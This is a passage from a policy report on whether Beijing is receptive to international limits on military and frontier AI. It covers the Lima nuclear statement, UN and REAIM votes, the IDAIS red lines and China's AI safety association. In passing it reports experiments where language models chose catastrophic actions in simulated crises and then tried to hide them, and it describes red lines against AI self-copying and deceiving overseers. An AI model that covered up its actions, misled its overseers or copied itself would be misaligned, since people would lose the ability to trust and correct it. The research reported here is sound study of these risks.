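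Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many military experts, including former officers, fear a similar situation, in which false or corrupted data leads to a hasty launch. Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar who wrote the chapter on military AI in the CISS collection, argues that a promise about the final decision cannot prevent this because armed forces are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform and advise leaders. In his view, governments therefore have to manage far more than who makes that decision.

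Eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, the experts had published a better test in the American glossary, which set out three conditions for meaningful control. By that test, the president in this example would not have had meaningful control, because he could not check the machine's output. Xi and Biden could have adopted those conditions or written their own.

Verification would have been much harder, because inspectors would need to see the software and procedures of nuclear command, which are among any government's most closely guarded secrets. Sun, who wants to extend the principle to other strategic weapons, concedes that neither country is likely to become more transparent soon. He also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that both countries should consider how AI might improve them.

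### Did the experts persuade Beijing?

The case that the experts influenced the two governments rests mainly on timing. A few weeks before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The presidents announced a nearly identical position about seven months later. At the 2025 webinar, Kahl proudly noted the match, and Forrest credited the glossary.

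The idea could have reached the leadership through the dialogue. CISS says the foreign ministry commissions research from it, and Fu is a former vice minister. Qi writes that Track 2 talks on AI have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example and adds that the experts' ideas still need to overcome bureaucratic barriers before they can shape military decisions. Nobody has publicly shown that the nuclear principle reached Xi from the dialogue, or described how it would have done so.

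The principle did not start with the dialogue either. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using American nuclear weapons, so American officials did not need Track 2 experts to suggest asking China for a similar promise. The two teams may have agreed easily because neither government wanted to let a machine control its nuclear weapons.

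Gewirtz does not mention the dialogue when he explains why Beijing changed its mind. The Biden administration pushed hard to discuss AI safety, he says, and Beijing at first gave it "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls and did not want such a conversation in the middle of a technology race. Sullivan also raised the subject with Wang Yi, the foreign minister. In Gewirtz's view, Beijing agreed when it realised that the world expected the two strongest countries to show leadership, and that talking had "little downside".

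Gewirtz's account is limited because it describes how AI safety got onto the leaders' agenda, which is broader than the nuclear statement, and because a former official has reason to credit his own government's persistence. But Kahl and Forrest have as much reason to credit a dialogue that one of them leads and the other funds, and Gewirtz at least worked in the government that was making the request.

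The experts probably helped a little. After five years of discussion, the foreign ministry could consult Chinese scholars who knew the subject and had heard the American arguments. The dialogue may also have helped by showing American officials that China would agree to this request.

The experts' other proposals make it hard to believe that the talks played a larger role. In 2020 Fu listed several restraints on AI weapons, and by 2024 the two teams had agreed that such weapons should comply with the laws of war. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and forbid attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. In the White House's account of Lima, the presidents took up none of this beyond a general call for prudence. They chose the item that Washington had already accepted for itself and that was probably the easiest for Beijing to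 accept.

The promise was easy for China to make because of its existing nuclear policy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China will never be the first to use nuclear weapons and that this policy will not change. A government that intends to fire only after an enemy has done so has less need for a machine that can launch within seconds. It might still want one if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders, so the promise has some value. But there is no public sign that China had to cancel or redesign anything to keep the promise.

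Xi's commitment constrains him slightly, because he made it in person to an American president and breaking it would be embarrassing if anyone found out. But few people could find out without inspections. Even an unreceptive government might well have agreed to the same words, so the Lima statement is weaker evidence of receptiveness than most specific concessions would be. The two governments have since returned to the subject and reached a further understanding on military decisions in November 2026.

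### What China has signed and declined

Proposals from other governments are a harder test, because China has less control over the wording. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore research school, records how China responded. At The Hague in 2023, China and the United States joined more than 50 countries in endorsing a "Call to Action". In Seoul in 2024 more than 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". The United States was one of them, but China was not. Neither endorsed "Pathways to Action", the document from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. (The Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* implies that China stayed out of the Hague text too, which is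 wrong.)

The Spanish document would have committed China to little and is not legally binding. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing, and countries would share information about their oversight only where national security allows. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed by the end of the summit, though *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45. The drafters had left out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, so that proposal does not explain why China didn't sign.

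China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, endorsed several of the same ideas. According to the ministry's account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li called for weapons to stay under human control at all times and for countries to keep to a "bottom line", or minimum standard, of prudence and responsibility. In the same speech he defended using AI to modernise China's armed forces.

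The fullest explanation of why China did not sign is unofficial and comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use" and feared the rules would lock in the West's lead. He added that China is catching up in military AI and wants room to develop and deploy its own systems, and that nobody could easily verify compliance with the rules.

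These reasons do not fit together well, because principles too vague to bind anyone would hardly have held back Chinese weapons. Vagueness had not put China off in 2023 either. Jin's point about catching up is more convincing, because it would explain why Beijing might sign a general appeal and then become warier as the texts grew more detailed.

China's votes at the United Nations follow a similar pattern. In 2023 it abstained on a resolution that mainly expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The First Committee approved that resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In December 2025 China abstained again, this time on a text that urged countries to finish preparing for negotiations. The General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes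 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

On the same day, the Assembly voted on AI in nuclear command for the first time, passing a resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, and since China was not among the nine opponents, it must have abstained. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it, which would include the software that misled the president in the example above. It did not ask states to remove AI from these systems. China therefore declined to support a demand quite close to what Xi had accepted in Lima. RSIS suggests that nuclear-armed states do not want anyone else to set conditions on their arsenals,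 which would explain why Beijing was more comfortable with one sentence agreed between two presidents.

The Assembly's third vote, on military AI in general, led only to informal talks in Geneva. China almost certainly voted in favour, since it is not listed among the countries that opposed or abstained.

| When | Proposal | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Hague "Call to Action" | Endorsed | Endorsed |
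| November 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons (committee vote) | Abstained | In favour |
| 2024 | Seoul "Blueprint for Action" | Declined | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear decisions | Agreed | Agreed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI in general | In favour (inferred) | Against |
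| February 2026 | A Coruña "Pathways to Action" | Declined | Declined |

By the end of 2025 the American record was worse than China's. The United States opposed all three resolutions that December, including the one on military AI in general, which it had supported a year earlier. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote its objection to "creating a global governance regime". China's position barely changed, and abstaining is less hostile to a proposal than voting against it. But China mostly supported texts that appealed for responsible conduct or set up more talks, and held back from more demanding ones. Lima is the exception, and there China's own nuclear policy made it easy to agree.

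### The weapon China would ban

In the Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), China's diplomats supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". They said countries should first agree on how to characterise the weapons and what the rules would cover.

That is a reasonable thing to settle first, since a treaty has to specify what it forbids. But China's own answer would forbid very little. In 2018 its delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks on these weapons, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

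- It is lethal.
- It carries out its entire task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns by itself and can expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

China presented these as the features of a single category, so the natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. A drone that chooses an enemy radar station and destroys it without an operator's approval would be autonomous under the American glossary, which covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". On that reading of China's list, the drone would not be unacceptable if its operator could call it back. Even if it could not be recalled, it would fall outside the category because it attacks only radar stations and so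 does not kill regardless of the target. If it also attacked anything that moved, it would still escape the ban unless it could teach itself new abilities.

Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since it might attack their own soldiers. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little. China also said in its paper that acceptable weapons must stay under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. This would be a serious limit if Beijing accepted it as a binding rule for all autonomous weapons outside the ban. As it stands, a drone that nobody can recall but attacks only radar stations is neither acceptable nor unacceptable under the paper's definitions.

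The United States does not ban such drones either. Qi explains that the Pentagon's directive requires weapons to leave commanders an appropriate level of human judgement, and requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons. The United States uses a broader definition because it is identifying weapons that need attention, whereas China is identifying weapons that countries should outlaw. A narrow definition is understandable for a ban, but it lets Beijing support a treaty in principle while keeping nearly every autonomous weapon its forces might want to use.

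China also wants these negotiations to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus and any member can block a rule. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that kill without human control. But in Geneva in November 2026, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and did not single out China. Because those two governments resisted stronger language, China has not yet had to show whether it would accept a ban that covers more weapons than its own definition does.

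## The scientists' red lines and Beijing's response

Chinese experts have accepted much stricter limits on AI in general than Beijing has accepted on AI weapons. In 2024 and 2025, Fu Ying and a group of leading Chinese scientists signed statements calling for a ban on AI systems with certain abilities and for outside checks on whether governments enforce it. Beijing has neither endorsed nor rejected these proposals. Its officials often say that people must stay in control of AI, but they leave out the specific limits and the inspections.

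### Five lines that no AI should cross

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to IDAIS, the organisation that runs the meetings takes no money from companies' AI labs. At the first meeting, near Oxford, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained a system. Russell agreed that developers who could not do this "cannot build or deploy their systems", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by his research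 centre, CHAI.

The experts drew up a list of prohibitions at their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. The full text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself, or create a new system at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- It should not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
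- It should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Three of these lines, on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception, prohibit a model from having a dangerous ability, not just from using it. A model that could hack into a bank and steal money unaided would violate the line on cyberattacks even if its owner only used it to test the bank's defences. This strict standard lets testers catch a dangerous model before it harms anyone. The line on deception is needed to enforce the others, because tests don't work if a model can hide its abilities.

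Other parts of the list are looser. The signatories did not define "unduly" in the red line on power-seeking, so a company could dispute almost any alleged violation. The first red line allows AI to do a growing share of the work of designing its successor, provided that people approve and help, but the signatories did not specify how much help is enough.

The experts also proposed ways to enforce the list. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, though the signatories gave no figure. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. International auditors would judge each country's regulations, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets.

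### How outsiders would check

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the group's September 2024 meeting in Venice, describes the checks in more detail. A company training a new model would first test whether the model had reached an early-warning threshold, a level of ability which suggests that it may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for a model below the threshold, but for one above it the company would have to write a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the system is safe. Independent auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records would check its claims. A government could also forbid further training or release until outside experts had approved the safety case.

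The signatories also proposed an international body that would bring together national safety authorities and make sure they registered models and prepared for emergencies. Governments might eventually verify each other's reports of large training runs through independent audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories acknowledged that many of these methods still needed research, and asked governments and philanthropists to fund it.

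The Venice plan therefore meets the hardest of the three standards for receptiveness, which is letting outsiders check that China is complying. No Chinese official has publicly accepted anything close to it.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, had a more urgent tone. Earlier statements had treated most of the danger as a future one, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that the signatories now believed some existing systems could and did undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. A red line is verifiable if someone outside the company can test whether a model has crossed it. A red line against "unduly" seeking power probably isn't verifiable, but one against self-copying probably is, since an evaluator can put a model in a sealed computer and see whether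 it makes a working copy of itself.

### Who signed

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show that few of the Chinese participants have any standing in foreign policy.

| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Those with foreign policy standing |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
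| Venice, September 2024 | 12 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi |

Gao is a professor of international relations at Fudan University. Xue belongs in the right-hand column because the foreign ministry relies on his institute and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Xue, Fu and Yao are prominent in CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety.

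Most of the others are scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four statements, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the first three. Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would restrict. Zhang Peng, the head of the AI developer Zhipu, signed in Beijing, as did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Signing was potentially risky for both men, though neither promised that his company would hold back a model.

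Fu's signature is the most relevant to Chinese diplomacy. By signing in Venice, she endorsed independent audits and the verification of governments' claims, but she asked for neither in her own remarks in Paris five months later. Most signatories are listed with a job title, but she is not. She may have seen herself as supporting the scientists in a personal capacity. Signing a group's text also takes less commitment than arguing for it oneself.

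None of the signatories appears to have held office in a Chinese ministry when they signed. Government officials could sign, as Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, did in Venice. The nearest Chinese equivalents are Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai. They work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank that helps set AI standards.

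Even Wei and Hu's signatures are a poor guide to the views of their employer, CAICT. In Shanghai, they signed a statement that some AI systems were already undermining human control. Four months later, CAICT published a long report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rated loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. It did recommend long-term monitoring.

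### Broader appeals, then a narrower one

Two larger campaigns followed in the autumn of 2025. On 22 September, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among them. Both scientists had already signed every IDAIS statement, so their names add little to what we know about the foreign policy establishment.

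Beijing had a separate reason not to endorse this appeal. The organisers' press release named Audrey Tang, "Taiwan's first Digital Minister", among the policymakers who had signed, and Beijing objects to treating Taiwan's officials as members of a government. The state broadcaster CGTN still covered the appeal the next morning in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), so state media were evidently allowed to discuss the subject.

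In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such systems can be built safely and the public strongly supports building them. Chinese scientists were among those who signed. Beijing would find this ban harder to accept than the IDAIS red lines, which forbid only particular abilities. The Chinese government considers a failure to develop to be the greatest threat to its security, so it is unlikely to be the first to give up the most powerful form of AI.

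IDAIS moved towards a narrower request. Its experts met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), and concentrated on terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Signatories including Yao and Zhang warned in a declaration that groups with few technical skills will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Governments may find this request easier to accept, because they can cooperate against criminals without opening their own AI programmes to inspection.

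### What officials did with the proposals

After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The organisers did not name the officials or say what they liked, and officials can be enthusiastic about a statement without planning to act on it. After the Shanghai meeting, the organisers reported only that the experts had presented their statement to officials.

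One of the signatories, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, also met Chen Jining and Long Teng in Shanghai that month. Chen is the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long is a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control over AI with them, but the official summaries do not identify the risks they discussed. Both hosts spoke about balancing development with safety, as Chinese officials nearly always do.

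The World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the scientists finished. Premier Li Qiang argued there that humanity should always control AI. His published message on safety was very similar to his message a year earlier, so the scientists had no visible effect on it. At a meeting of ministers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, emphasised narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI.

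The conference's Global AI Governance Action Plan is closer to the Venice statement. Its provisions on emergency responses, sharing information about threats, and mutually recognised safety tests all resemble parts of that statement. But the safety provisions Concordia AI lists include no banned capabilities or audits of governments. The central government also did not issue the plan directly, and nobody has publicly identified the agencies that would carry it out.

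Official statements have come closest to the third red line, on weapons of mass destruction. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control which warned that combining AI with dual-use chemicals, those with both peaceful and military uses, was becoming riskier. According to Concordia AI, this was apparently the first document directly from the central government to highlight that danger. China had recently helped to host a workshop on the subject with the international chemical weapons watchdog. The white paper identifies a risk that the scientists had also raised, but it does not specify what an AI model must be unable to do.

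### Two kinds of red line in Wuzhen

Experts again wrote the most ambitious proposal to come out of an official Chinese event. The CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen every year. On 8 November 2025, the conference's AI committee released a global AI safety report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge (China Daily, 2025). About 40 experts contributed, including some from state media, state telecoms companies and CAICT.

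*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, cites the IDAIS meetings approvingly and proposes a new platform under the United Nations. The platform would have a mandate from the General Assembly, set standards, and hold "necessary implementation and oversight authority". Governments could take on binding duties through international conventions. The proposal is modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The paper also proposes joint restrictions on AI in sensitive areas related to weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and emergency procedures for halting the release of a dangerous model.

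These ideas are close to what the scientists wanted in Venice, but the report suits Beijing better. It would put the UN in charge, where China has a Security Council veto and many friends among developing countries. It also criticises export controls and "small cliques" of countries that write rules for everyone else.

The CAC's connection to the conference gives the proposal some official standing, and Concordia AI believes the proposal could influence the regulator's thinking. Concordia AI would welcome that, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and had urged governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to agree on red lines (Concordia AI published his remarks). Its doubts deserve attention because they go against what it wants. It found that official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety, and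 concluded that experts were driving the discussion without the top leadership.

The day after the report came out, officials at the same conference also called for "red lines". *Senior officials call for legal 'red lines' in AI development* (Jiang, 2025) quotes Li Mingzheng, a vice minister of justice, who promised that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI. Li was talking about domestic law, though a foreign reader who had followed the September appeal might have thought that Beijing was responding to it. Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, speaking at the same session, named data security, algorithmic bias and deepfakes as the new risks. In Jiang's account, neither man proposed an agreement with other countries or mentioned AI that copies itself or deceives its overseers.

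### The ministry's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different kind of limit when he asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, in the translation of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

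Guo was probably objecting at least partly to the portrayal of China as a threat, though in English he seems to dismiss the dangers of AI. In Chinese he criticised people who spread *weixie xushi*, which Global Times translated more literally as "threat narratives". The reporter he was answering had mentioned both Amodei's call to slow down and his claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security.

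He had reason to, because Amodei had combined the two subjects. In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and argued for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety means when Washington is also denying it computing power.

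On 15 September Bloomberg asked the ministry to explain its position further. The question also covered the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons, according to Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). In the softer reply that followed, Guo called for prompt safeguards. He also pointed to China's new AI safety framework and said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The published accounts do not report him saying whether development should slow down or how China judges the biological danger.

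Guo's two answers in effect reject Amodei's terms but leave open the idea of slowing down. They are even weaker evidence of Beijing's position on the scientists' red lines, since a country could forbid AI to copy itself and still develop everything else as fast as possible. Beijing also had no official American offer to consider. The day before Guo first spoke, President Trump had played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

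### Permission or lack of influence?

Some observers would read Beijing's silence about the scientists' proposals as tacit permission, and there is a good case for this. Two of the IDAIS meetings took place in China, and senior officials came to hear the results. A conference run by the CAC published Zeng's plan. In January 2026 scholars from China, the United States and elsewhere launched a project in Beijing on agreeing guardrails for AI (Zhang 2026, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing*). Fu and Xue signed three statements over sixteen months and stayed prominent. This would be surprising if the leadership had decided that red lines were unacceptable, because experts in China's political system avoid contradicting the Party.

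However, Beijing can allow discussion of a limit without being willing to accept it. Even if it never adopts a red line, its officials learn from these meetings what worries foreign scientists.

The other reading is that the experts have little influence. In the documents and speeches discussed here, officials have not adopted any of the five lines as an international limit or accepted an outside audit in more than two years. CAICT's ranking suggests that even technical advisers within the state disagree about how urgent the problem is. But people with similar fears do reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned in public that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control, the danger behind the first red line. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

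Both readings are probably true. The leadership seems content to let experts explore red lines with foreigners, but has not been persuaded to adopt them. Hinton, Bengio and Russell have not persuaded Western governments to adopt the five lines either, so Beijing's silence is not strong evidence that China is unusually resistant.

One silence from Beijing is only weak evidence that it is unreceptive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a receptive government would publicly back such a statement one time in five, and an unreceptive government never would. One silence would then lower the probability that Beijing is receptive from 50% to about 44%. Five silences, one for each of the three IDAIS statements from 2024 and 2025 and the two autumn appeals, would lower it to about 25% if the decisions were independent. They probably weren't, since a government that had chosen to wait for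 Washington would stay silent every time.

Beijing may also like the idea of limits but distrust the people who would define them. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, the CISS fellow who worked on the AI glossary, supports continuous and independent verification and argues that rivals can build it without trusting each other first. But she also complains that terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" have become tools of American industrial policy that help control access to markets. The Venice signatories, including the founder of her own centre, had asked developers for safety cases and suggested using market access to punish countries that do not comply. Dong supports verification and still sees those terms as a way to shut China out, so officials are likely to be even more suspicious.

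China may also lack the legal tools to enforce a red line at home. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development of AI that could threaten human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. According to Concordia AI, he acknowledges that Chinese legal experts do not agree on whether China needs a comprehensive AI law.

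## The founding of China's AI safety association

Some of the experts who signed the scientists' red lines had more success when they asked for something smaller, a Chinese version of the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. In February 2025 they launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) with the government's support. The association is good evidence that well-placed advisers can get Beijing to back an idea from abroad. But it has no staff or budget of its own and no power over Chinese companies, so Beijing gave up very little by supporting it.

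*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, gives the fullest account of the association's founding. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, which gives him good sources and perhaps some sympathy for them.

### From Bletchley to Paris

A few Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. Regulators were more concerned with online content, but by 2023 more people in China shared the scientists' worry. That May, Chinese academics and business leaders joined foreign colleagues in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chinese researchers also developed tests for dangerous abilities, such as SALAD-Bench, which checks among other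 things whether a language model will help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 gave these experts an example to follow. Britain made frontier risks the focus and invited China despite fierce opposition. Beijing sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). At the summit, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute for AI safety. Britain's planned to test new models for abilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues report that some of China's leading AI thinkers then grew increasingly keen to set up a Chinese counterpart.

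China also had a practical reason to want an AI safety institute, since without one it had no obvious body to send to the international network of such institutes. A group of governments agreed to form that network in Seoul in May 2024, and China was not among them. The ten initial members, which included Kenya and Singapore, met in San Francisco that November. A few Chinese experts joined some of the sessions, but China was not a formal member. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had shut China out, or whether Beijing had moved too slowly or feared a public rejection.

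Meanwhile the idea was spreading in Beijing. At a conference there in June 2024, several Chinese speakers responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an AI researcher based in the United States, raised AI safety. A month later, the Third Plenum called for AI oversight, which some people took as a sign that top leaders cared about frontier risks. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the official institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent such an institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who was among the quickest to act, gave a speech at the United Nations in September with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used.

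### A network instead of an agency

The founders ended the contest by bringing most of the contenders into one association. CnAISDA's eight founding members are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three research labs (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) and two think tanks under the industry ministry (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). The China Center for Information Industry Development had little record in AI policy and mainly supports industry, including chipmakers. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative help, or to argue for development in a group that mostly argues for safety.

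They also argue that a network let the government avoid choosing one organisation over the others. Canada, France and India had already divided the job among existing organisations, so China could do the same without looking unusual. A new agency with the power to test models would have been much harder to create. The regulators that already share responsibility for AI would have had to give some of it up, and Chinese companies would have faced another check before releasing their models.

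The drawback is that every member also does other work. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* points out that Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy develop AI models as well as studying their risks. This gives them some reason to be lenient toward models like their own.

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. (MIRI's memo gives the date as June, possibly because the Carnegie study appeared that month.) The founders presented a six-point document that put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and gave national safety institutes a large role. They wanted scientists and governments to agree on risks and red lines, and the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The second goal is ambitious in a country whose companies favour open-weight models, and the founders did not explain how anyone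 would curb such a model after its release.

Singer and colleagues reproduce the document in both English and Chinese. In the English text, the founders ask for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but in the Chinese text they ask only for early warning about such systems. Testers can measure a system against a threshold, while a warning could be anything from a formal alarm to a speech expressing concern. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Still, the Chinese text mentions red lines and threats to human survival, so the founders did not hide the alarming parts from Chinese readers.

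### What Xue Lan and Andrew Yao brought

Xue introduced the association in Paris, and his institute at Tsinghua was one of the two hosts. His committee's 2021 call for human control of AI showed that he knows how to put safety concerns into terms Chinese officials can use. He was the lead drafter of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. Two months later he signed the scientists' statement in Venice, which had nearly the same title. Xue also has long experience with foreigners, including as dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua that draws about 80% of its students from outside China.

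Yao gave the project scientific prestige, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which he leads, was the other host in Paris. Xi has publicly praised his scientific work in a letter, and graduates of Tsinghua's elite "Yao Class" have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. Officials would find it hard to dismiss him as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. His warnings are unusually blunt. In Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi's letter probably makes it safer for Yao to express this fear, though it does not show that Xi shares it.

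Yao's institutions also test the risks they warn about. In March 2025, researchers there and elsewhere tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Many of the models chose a catastrophic action without any malicious instruction and then tried to cover it up, and models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Simulations can't show how often this would happen in real use, but Yao's colleagues can now cite their own experiments when they discuss loss of control with officials.

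Fu Ying publicised the association in Paris and in print, although its website did not list her among its experts. She wrote that the association had government support, but as a retired diplomat she could not confirm this officially.

In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI identifies this as the first public confirmation of government support by an official. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's speech is consistent with that guess but doesn't prove it.

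The support does not seem to include money. CnAISDA began with no budget or staff of its own, and ChinaTalk described it in October 2026 as a network of people who already worked elsewhere. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. Beijing's approval of a network of existing institutions was not the costly signal that paying for laboratories and testers would have been.

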